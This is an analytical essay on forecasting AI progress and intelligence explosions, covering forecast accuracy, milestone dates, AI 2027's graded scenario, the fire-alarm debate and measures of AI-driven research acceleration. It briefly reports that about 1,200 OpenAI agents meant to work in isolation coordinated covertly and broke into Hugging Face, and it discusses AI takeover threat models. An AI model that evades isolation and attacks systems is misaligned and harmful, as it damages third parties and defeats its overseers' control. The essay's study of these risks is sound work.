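Extending a trend line requires no special skill. Forecasting tournaments test whether people who also use their judgement do better. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed covered several tests related to AI research, as well as AI's wider effects.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
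| Repairing real software | 88 percent | 81 percent |
| Hacking competition tasks | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60 percent | 73 percent |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40 percent | 41 percent |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

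These are good forecasts for tests on which scores were rising fast. FrontierMath stood at 2 percent when the survey began, although OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 percent while the survey was still open. The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half and those who expected it later did about equally well on the tests, so people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing by decades about what the scores will lead to.

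Forecasters with a better general record did worse on AI. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in tournaments about politics and world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them and specialists in several fields to estimate the risks of the century and answer many short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

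Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, joined a later panel run by the same institute. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI systems reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, as respondents to the other survey had forecast months earlier, and 94 percent by September 2026. Both groups were informed, but their forecasts were very different, and there was no obvious way to tell at the time which group to trust.

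### The surprises of 2026

In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a top-ranked open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. By his account, AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

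The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems resolved around the same time. In a December 2026 LessWrong post, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Hardly anyone had foreseen this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who did, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

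Forecasters could watch the FrontierMath scores rise throughout this period, but they did not know how high the scores would have to be before AI started to solve problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Seismologists have a similar difficulty, since they can measure the strain building on a fault but do not know how much strain will cause an earthquake.

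Scores can also rise too suddenly for a trend to be useful. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Todd admits that he mistakenly treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent like one from 10 to 12, which makes such jumps look stranger than they are. When scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, because both are doublings.

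The mathematical results changed some people's minds about AI as a whole. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. However, computers can check the answers in mathematics, so progress may not be as fast in work that depends on judgement.

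### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of the forecasts that missed in the last two years underestimated AI progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI specialists were somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research unusually fast, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

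Research inside the companies also sped up more than expected. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because of AI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

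The direction of the error depends on the question and the period, though. Prieto found no overall bias in the Metaculus tournament, because the forecasters were too low on test scores and too high on computing power and the number of papers. The respondents to the 2025 survey overestimated public concern about technology. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Todd also chose a period in which progress accelerated. Anyone who extends past growth will predict too little progress in such a period, and would have predicted too much if progress had stalled.

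Older predictions of human-level AI usually gave dates that were too early. I. J. Good, for example, expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some more than half a century old. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the prediction won't soon be tested. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to predictions that had already failed.

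If forecasters knew that they tended to err in one direction, they could correct for it. By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped averaging the old pace and the new one, and his later forecasts were more accurate. But forecasters can also overcorrect. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, which the two companies had passed by July. Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

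### Dates for milestones

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what level of ability counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, used METR's time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that this method has large weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether the time horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate or ever faster, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

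In that August update, the group wrote that its dates had hardly changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. In November, METR published its study of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, had given only about a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that had occurred. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. This three-year shift within three months shows that Lifland's earlier date was less certain than he had believed.

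Forecast dates have also moved in both directions. In November 2025, a year before this change, Kokotajlo had just pushed his dates back. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as a defeat for people who expected AI to transform the world soon. He declared that human-level AI would not come during President Trump's second term, which is also a very confident forecast, and nobody can fully check it until January 2029. Over a longer period, forecasts have tended to move earlier. On Metaculus, the average predicted wait until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, while the passage of time alone would have reduced it to 45.

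Toby Ord concludes that nearly everyone should hold what he calls broad timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow range of dates, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, and his median was 2030. But he put a 10 percent chance on dates before about 2027 and another 10 percent on dates after 2050. When Ord divided this distribution by presidential term, 28 percent fell in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later.

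The most likely year and the median thus leave out much of what Kokotajlo believed. Ord suspects that some disagreements about dates come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, two people with similar forecasts may seem to disagree because one stresses that AI might transform the world within a few years and the other that it will more likely take 10 or 20 years.

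Forecasts at the end of 2026 still differ by more than two decades. In a November debate, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a slower transition, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May, before most of the year's surprises, and reported their answers in June.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
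|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel, superforecasters | AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century |
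| Panel, experts | The same | Median 2050, if this century |

### Two sceptics

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, dismissed such dates in his 2022 essay *Superintelligence*, which responded to newspaper headlines, including one that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. He wrote that there is "no scientific basis for making such predictions", because research can be stuck on a problem for a long time or advance rapidly after a breakthrough. He added that people should be more wary of a date the more precise it looks.

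The later record does not contradict this advice about precise dates. A researcher who in 2022 named the month in which AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis would not have been credible, even if the month had turned out to be right. But Bengio's reason also supports a wide distribution of dates, since a field that may stall or leap could reach a milestone soon or much later. He was confident about some things, such as that people can build machines smarter than themselves, but he considered it far from certain that these could be wildly smarter. Chan and colleagues' paper on the speed of an intelligence explosion, which he later co-wrote, leaves the starting date open.

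Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, raises objections in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that apply to probabilities as well. He reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Forecasters can leave the question vague and each answer a slightly different one, or they can spend a lot of effort on an exact definition that may miss what people care about. The milestones in the table above also differ. Erdil's full automation demands more than beating nearly all professionals in office work, so part of the gap between the dates may reflect different milestones rather than disagreement about AI. To deal with this problem, Sempere prefers to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers.

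Some of the most important questions, such as whether humanity will lose control of AI, will be answered only when it is too late to use the answers, so forecasters cannot learn from their mistakes. A warning may also lead people to prevent the event, which makes the forecast look wrong.

Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening each year, which takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it does, people who say the chance is zero have a better record than people who correctly say 2 percent. Even after it arrives, the two groups can score almost the same on the usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. Over 49 quiet years and one disaster, a forecaster who always says 2 percent gets 49 × 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.98 in total, and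 one who always says zero gets 1.00.

There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast far ahead. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who discovered superforecasters, as writing in 2015 that nobody has shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years out beyond the obvious. In Tetlock's own research, experts' accuracy fell close to chance after five years. A later study by Tetlock and colleagues looks more encouraging. Experts forecasting 25 years ahead achieved an average Brier score of 0.07 (lower is better), while someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. But the study covered things that change slowly, such as borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Forecasters can do well on these by expecting no change, which doesn't work for AI.

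There is little evidence on how well people forecast AI progress. Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead, but the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, and the result may not hold for a decade ahead. Machines may become better forecasters than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test. But AI forecasts, like human ones, can be scored only once the answers are known.

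### What a forecast spread over decades still says

Ord imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's distribution explained and replies that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers this a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. But he adds that the policymaker's version leaves out some information.

Someone who knew nothing about the timing and spread the chance evenly over the next hundred years would give about 3 percent to the remainder of the current presidential term. Kokotajlo gave it 28 percent, about nine times as much. He also gave a substantial chance to waits of more than a decade, which somebody certain of an intelligence explosion in 2027 would rule out.

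Earthquake forecasts are similarly wide. In the earlier example of a region with one magnitude 7 earthquake per century, the wait for the next one has an 80 percent range from about 10 to 230 years. The upper end is about 22 times the lower end, compared with 33 times for Ord's range of 3 to 100 years. Engineers still use the earthquake forecast because they need the chance of strong shaking during a building's life, not the date of the next earthquake.

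AI forecasters have no catalogue of past events to count, and events they had given a small chance have happened too often, such as the mathematics medal at 2.3 percent and a great open problem at 7 percent. A list of such surprises is limited evidence, because people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true, but it does suggest that many AI forecasters' ranges are too narrow. Wider ranges would usually give more probability to both very early and very late dates.

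Forecasters also disagree less about the next few years than their medians suggest. Among those cited here, median dates are more than ten years apart, but the estimated chance of an upheaval within a few years varies by a factor of about three. Erdil, whose median is 2040, gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ord gives about the same chance to transformative AI within five years. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35 to 65 percent before 2028 is two to three times as high, for a slightly different milestone and a shorter period. These forecasters all chose to study the question, and a random sample of economists might well give lower numbers.

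## Whether the possible forms can be listed in advance

Premise 2 of the earthquake argument is that nobody knows in advance what form an intelligence explosion would take. This could mean that nobody knows which of the listed forms would occur, or that nobody can make a useful list. The first is a much milder kind of ignorance. A doctor whose patient has chest pain may not know the cause, but can name the ten or so conditions that account for nearly all cases, and knows which are common. The premise is plainly true in the milder sense. It is true in the stronger sense only if people cannot draw up a list that is short enough to use and likely to contain the form that occurs.

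### How researchers sort the possibilities

Intelligence explosions could differ in speed, in their feedback loops, in how many companies or countries lead, and in whether machines or enhanced people become more intelligent.

Opinions on speed range from hours to decades. Vinge mentions a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that one year would most likely bring three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten. For technology as a whole, Forethought expects a century of progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the first atomic bomb test would have followed the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide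 how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

The feedback could run through software alone, through software and chips, or through the whole industrial economy. Chan and colleagues explain that software feedback is the quickest because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Forethought also expects explosive industrial growth, in which AI would help expand the physical economy that supports it. These types could follow one another, but they differ in who could take part. A software explosion might happen in a few data centres, but an industrial one would need factories, mines and power stations, and no AI company owns enough of these today.

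The number of leaders matters because a small lead could grow. Chan and colleagues argue that companies and states can limit each other's power only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. If one developer pulled ahead, it might gain lasting power over everyone else. If several developers stayed close, or if their methods leaked, power would be more evenly spread, but they would have less time to stop and fix problems.

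Most current research is about increasing the intelligence of machines, but Vinge also considered enhancing people's. He also distinguished a mind that is like a human one but much faster from a mind that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life.

With three speeds, three types of feedback, one or several leaders, and machines or people, there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Many make little sense. For example, genetic enhancement could not cause an explosion within months, because children take about 20 years to grow up. A complete list also has to include futures in which no explosion happens, either because the feedback is too weak or because companies and governments slow development, which Mowshowitz treats as a real possibility.

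### Where AI researchers agree

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 specialists from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere about how AI might automate AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 17 of them described much the same path, in which AI first makes programmers faster, then handles parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally carries out whole cycles of research on its own.

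Developments since then have followed the early part of this path. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The specialists' predictions began to diverge at the point where AI develops AI by itself. The study's clearest description of the path comes from a company researcher, who also compared the end of that path to an event horizon and said, "I just, like, can't see what it looks like".

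They also disagreed about how hard it will be to get that far. Company researchers mostly thought small improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected to need new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Sixteen voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. One company researcher objected to the idea that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement to work, because he saw it as a gradual process that had already begun.

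Twenty of the specialists gave a clear answer on whether companies would release AI systems that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such systems for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

The agreement of 17 of the 25 participants on the early path is weaker evidence than it seems. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues also found that people in similar institutions tended to think alike. Company researchers regularly discussed self-improvement at work, whereas one doctoral student said that an academic who raised it might seem like a crackpot. People who have heard the same arguments will tend to list the same possibilities and overlook the same ones.

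### Vinge's four routes today

Older lists provide a better test because we can compare them with later events. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

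The computer route is now far ahead, and AI systems already do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

The internet supplied most of the text from which today's AI systems learned, a contribution Vinge did not list. It has not itself become intelligent, as he suggested a network might. Something nearer to his idea happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, and many of them took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. However, each agent was already a capable AI system, so the case fits the computer route as much as the network route.

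Closer links between people and computers have produced useful partnerships but no superhuman people. Brain implants allow some paralysed patients to control a computer by thought. Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams did well for some years, but the best chess programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner. If research follows the same pattern, human-AI partnerships might be only a stage on the way to superhuman computers.

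The biological route is the slowest. Some companies let parents choose between embryos using genetic scores linked to intelligence, but the expected gain is a few IQ points at most. A child born today is unlikely to do research before the late 2040s.

Vinge's list therefore included the route that is now ahead, but he misjudged which route would be easiest. He thought it "very likely" that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building a purely artificial one, because people had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. Of the projects to amplify human intelligence, he thought the internet was progressing fastest and might lead to the singularity first. Somebody who prepared in 1993 for all four routes, rather than only for Vinge's favourite, would have been ready for the right one.

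He also misjudged how the change would look to people close to it. He imagined researchers whose models had all been "catatonic" until one suddenly woke up while they were merely adjusting some parameters. Instead, AI systems became more capable year after year in public view, though with some sudden jumps on particular tests. His window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left, and forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 think he may still be right about the timing.

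### A detailed story and its grades

The four routes include little about who would be involved or the order of events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes both in detail. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research and goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, with a Chinese rival close behind. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They published two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which development slows down.

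*AI 2027* presented its story as a best guess but also as "one of many possible futures". Its team considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a member of the team, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, meaning that about one future in five would move faster.

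Several people have since compared the story with events, including its own creators.

| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| An AI trained to program also becomes a good hacker (late 2025) | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in major software (April 2026) |
| The leading company keeps its best model from the public (January 2027) | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations (April 2026) |
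| The leader's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI scores 85 percent at repairing real software (mid-2025) | 74.5 percent |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Zero to two months |
| China's government brings the country's AI projects together (mid-2026) | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The overall grade changed several times. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Taking the median of the individual predictions instead gave 84 percent, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's November study of Anthropic, that the acceleration caused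 by AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected to the 65 percent figure because it came mainly from test scores, data centre construction and other measures that are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. The story's own creators estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of what they had predicted by then. The project pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since passed the story's prediction. The later claim that AI research is ahead of schedule is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

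Quantities are easier to grade than plot events. After a year, a forecaster at FutureSearch, a company that contributed to the story's original timeline forecast, looked for parallels between the story and real events. In *AI 2027 Update* (2026), he reported an unnerving number but admitted that he could not measure how many details were right or how close they were. In the story, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it had refused to cross certain lines, and a judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch treats this as a parallel because in both cases officials or managers interpreted a commitment to safety as disloyalty. A stricter grader could call it a miss, since nobody had decided in advance what would count as a match.

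The story's predictions have been accurate enough to show that people can sometimes foresee the main features of the next year or two, including some that seemed far-fetched at first. But all the grades so far cover the period before AI takes over AI research in the story. The two endings, in which superintelligent systems shape events, remain untested, and they begin roughly where the specialists Field interviewed stopped agreeing.

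### Why detail makes a story less likely

Suppose a story about an intelligence explosion has five features. Software feedback starts it, an American company leads, that company is at least three months ahead, the government becomes closely involved, and the whole thing happens before 2030. If each feature has a 70 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

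The story as a whole is probably wrong, even though each part is probably right. A sixth feature of the same kind would reduce the chance that the whole story is right to 12 percent.

Real features are seldom independent. For example, a company with a long lead might be more likely to attract the government's attention. If the first feature has a 70 percent chance and each of the others has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 46 percent chance. That chance can never exceed 70 percent, because a story cannot be more likely than its least likely part. If the features tend to exclude one another, it could be as low as zero.

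People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it, because details make a story easier to imagine. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although relations could also have broken off for other reasons.

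A list of alternatives has the opposite effect. Vinge was confident that superhuman intelligence would come partly because there were several routes to it. If four independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Vinge's routes were not independent. He wrote that three of them depended largely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress could have blocked all three. Even so, people can be fairly confident that an event will occur in some form while giving each detailed version a low probability.

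A scenario can be useful even if some of its details are wrong. *AI 2027* was wrong about the size of the leader's advantage and, so far, about China, but its account of AI that writes code and finds security flaws was still informative. A planner can assess each feature of a scenario separately and replace only those that prove wrong.

### The form that nobody listed

Even a list of broad classes may omit the one that occurs. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some participants saw a version that left out several common causes, such as a faulty ignition system. They should have added the full share of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they added only a fraction of it. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

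Anyone who lists forms of an intelligence explosion should therefore reserve some probability for forms not on the list, though it is hard to decide how much. If three classes have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the forecaster reserves 15 percent for an unlisted class, the three original chances fall to 42.5, 25.5 and 17 percent.

Forecasters could estimate the chance that a list omits what eventually happens by counting how often earlier lists did. If k out of n earlier lists did, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from few cases, gives the next list a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so. If ten comparable lists had all included what happened, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of omitting it. But no intelligence explosion has occurred, so n is zero and the formula gives one half, which reflects only the lack of data. Lists for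 earlier technologies could supply more cases, but forecasters would disagree about which ones are comparable.

Another way to estimate how many forms are missing is to compare lists from people who have not consulted each other. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second one. If two people each list ten forms and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5. Together they have named 12, so they have probably missed very little. If only four are on both lists, the estimated total is 25, of which they have named 16. The method doesn't estimate how likely each form is, and it needs independent lists. People who study intelligence explosions have mostly read Good, Vinge and each other, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of missing forms will be too low.

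In practice, forecasters rely on judgement. The AI Futures Project faced a similar problem with dates in August 2026, when its members adjusted their model's results for factors it might omit. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of automated programming by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60 percent, partly because of unknown factors. Lifland and colleagues report that Lifland had changed an earlier model's date from the end of 2028 to 2030 for the same reason, and was glad he had. But the group had allowed mainly for unknown obstacles, and the surprise in November was an acceleration, so any allowance for the unknown should cover surprises in both directions.

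A forecaster can avoid omissions by defining classes that cover every case. For example, software feedback either is enough to cause an explosion or is not, and there will be one leader, several or none. But a class that covers everything else may contain things nobody has imagined, and a planner learns little from knowing that one of them might happen. Forethought accepts this when it ends a list of future weapons with technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

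The reserve can be small for some questions but has to be large for others. An unlisted source of superhuman intelligence seems unlikely to overtake AI in the next few years, since it would start far behind. Once AI systems direct their own research, something missing from every list is much more likely to matter, for the reasons Vinge and Popper gave.

Premise 2 is therefore right that nobody can say which form an intelligence explosion would take, and nearly everything about its late stages is unknown. But there are only a few ways it could begin, and some are much more likely than others. On present evidence, an explosion would most probably start with AI improving software inside a handful of companies, and improvements in chips and industry would follow more slowly, if at all. The earthquake argument can still hold if a specific response requires knowing which form will occur, but not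 if a list of forms with rough probabilities is enough.

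## Whether there would be warning signs

If an intelligence explosion starts with AI improving software inside a few companies, people in those companies should first see AI take over more and more of the research. Seismologists have no comparable warning of an earthquake. But nobody can show that any sign reliably precedes an intelligence explosion, because one has never happened. The dispute is therefore over a weaker claim, that enough people would recognise the approach of very powerful AI in time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that they would not, and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that they probably would.

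### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who sat alone responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10 percent of the time. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm people.

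Yudkowsky predicted that there would be plenty of evidence that human-level AI was approaching, but that no event before it existed would make it common knowledge that it was time to act. He compared such an event to a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave the building when one sounds, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

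One of his reasons was that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most people know less than the leading group, so an invention looks even further away to them. These are selected examples, though, and Leo Szilard took the chain reaction seriously years before Fermi did.

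Yudkowsky also thought that AI researchers judge how far off human-level AI is by how hard their own work feels. In his view, the work will always feel hard, because companies pay researchers to do what is only just possible. At a conference where most of a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that human-level AI was far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that AI would not score 80 percent on a test of ambiguous sentences, where it had recently scored between 50 and 60. Within a few months, a system scored about 70.

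People can explain away any single achievement. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier for a computer than they had thought. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who had watched a thousand Earths develop AI might know which achievements come ten years before the end, but we have only one Earth to observe.

### Hanson's visible problems

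Hanson took the contrary view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, mainly because he thought progress was not "lumpy", meaning it comes in many small pieces rather than a few large ones. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up little of the total improvement. Large insights also tend to need many small ones before they are useful.

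Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. If AI arrived in a single lump after an average wait of two centuries, the chance of it arriving would be about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it took thousands of small steps and people were halfway there, it would almost certainly not arrive next year. Hanson granted that a sudden explosion in one place would leave no time to react, but thought people overestimated its probability.

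He also relied on his judgement that human-level AI was at least a century away, and said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was almost there. He worried that such early warnings would do harm, because the public would learn to treat them as false alarms.

### What has happened since

Smooth progress in the past turned out to be a poor guide to how much was left, and Hanson's judgement of the distance has held up badly. Many experienced researchers now think AI may soon take over AI research, and Clark gives this about a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028.

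His claim about visible problems has held up better. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Yudkowsky had thought it quite possible that outsiders would see hardly any sign before the AI equivalent of Hiroshima. He also expected that even after blatant signs, people would say only that human-level AI might be 10 or 15 years away, but some now say it is two years away.

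Yudkowsky was right that the signs would not produce agreement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yudkowsky also guessed that sceptics near the end would say no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, though their papers are not yet very good, and many sceptics now say that AI lacks judgement.

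Hanson wanted researchers to track the automation of American jobs as a measure of AI progress. AI has so far had no large effect on overall employment, but it has clearly sped up AI research. Someone who watched only the job market would have missed the change most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### What companies and researchers measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the company's own research organisation. In mid-August, AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Agents also succeeded more often than in January, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

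Running time is easy to count, but an agent may achieve a great deal in eight hours or nothing. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. However, the company had much more computing power by then, so agents may not be the only cause.

At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 percent of approved code by May 2026. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That does not mean they do eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI can produce long-winded code very easily.

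Writing code is only part of research. On PostTrainBench, a test Clark describes, AI systems have to improve small language models through further training. By April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28 percent, about half the 51 percent that human researchers' versions scored.

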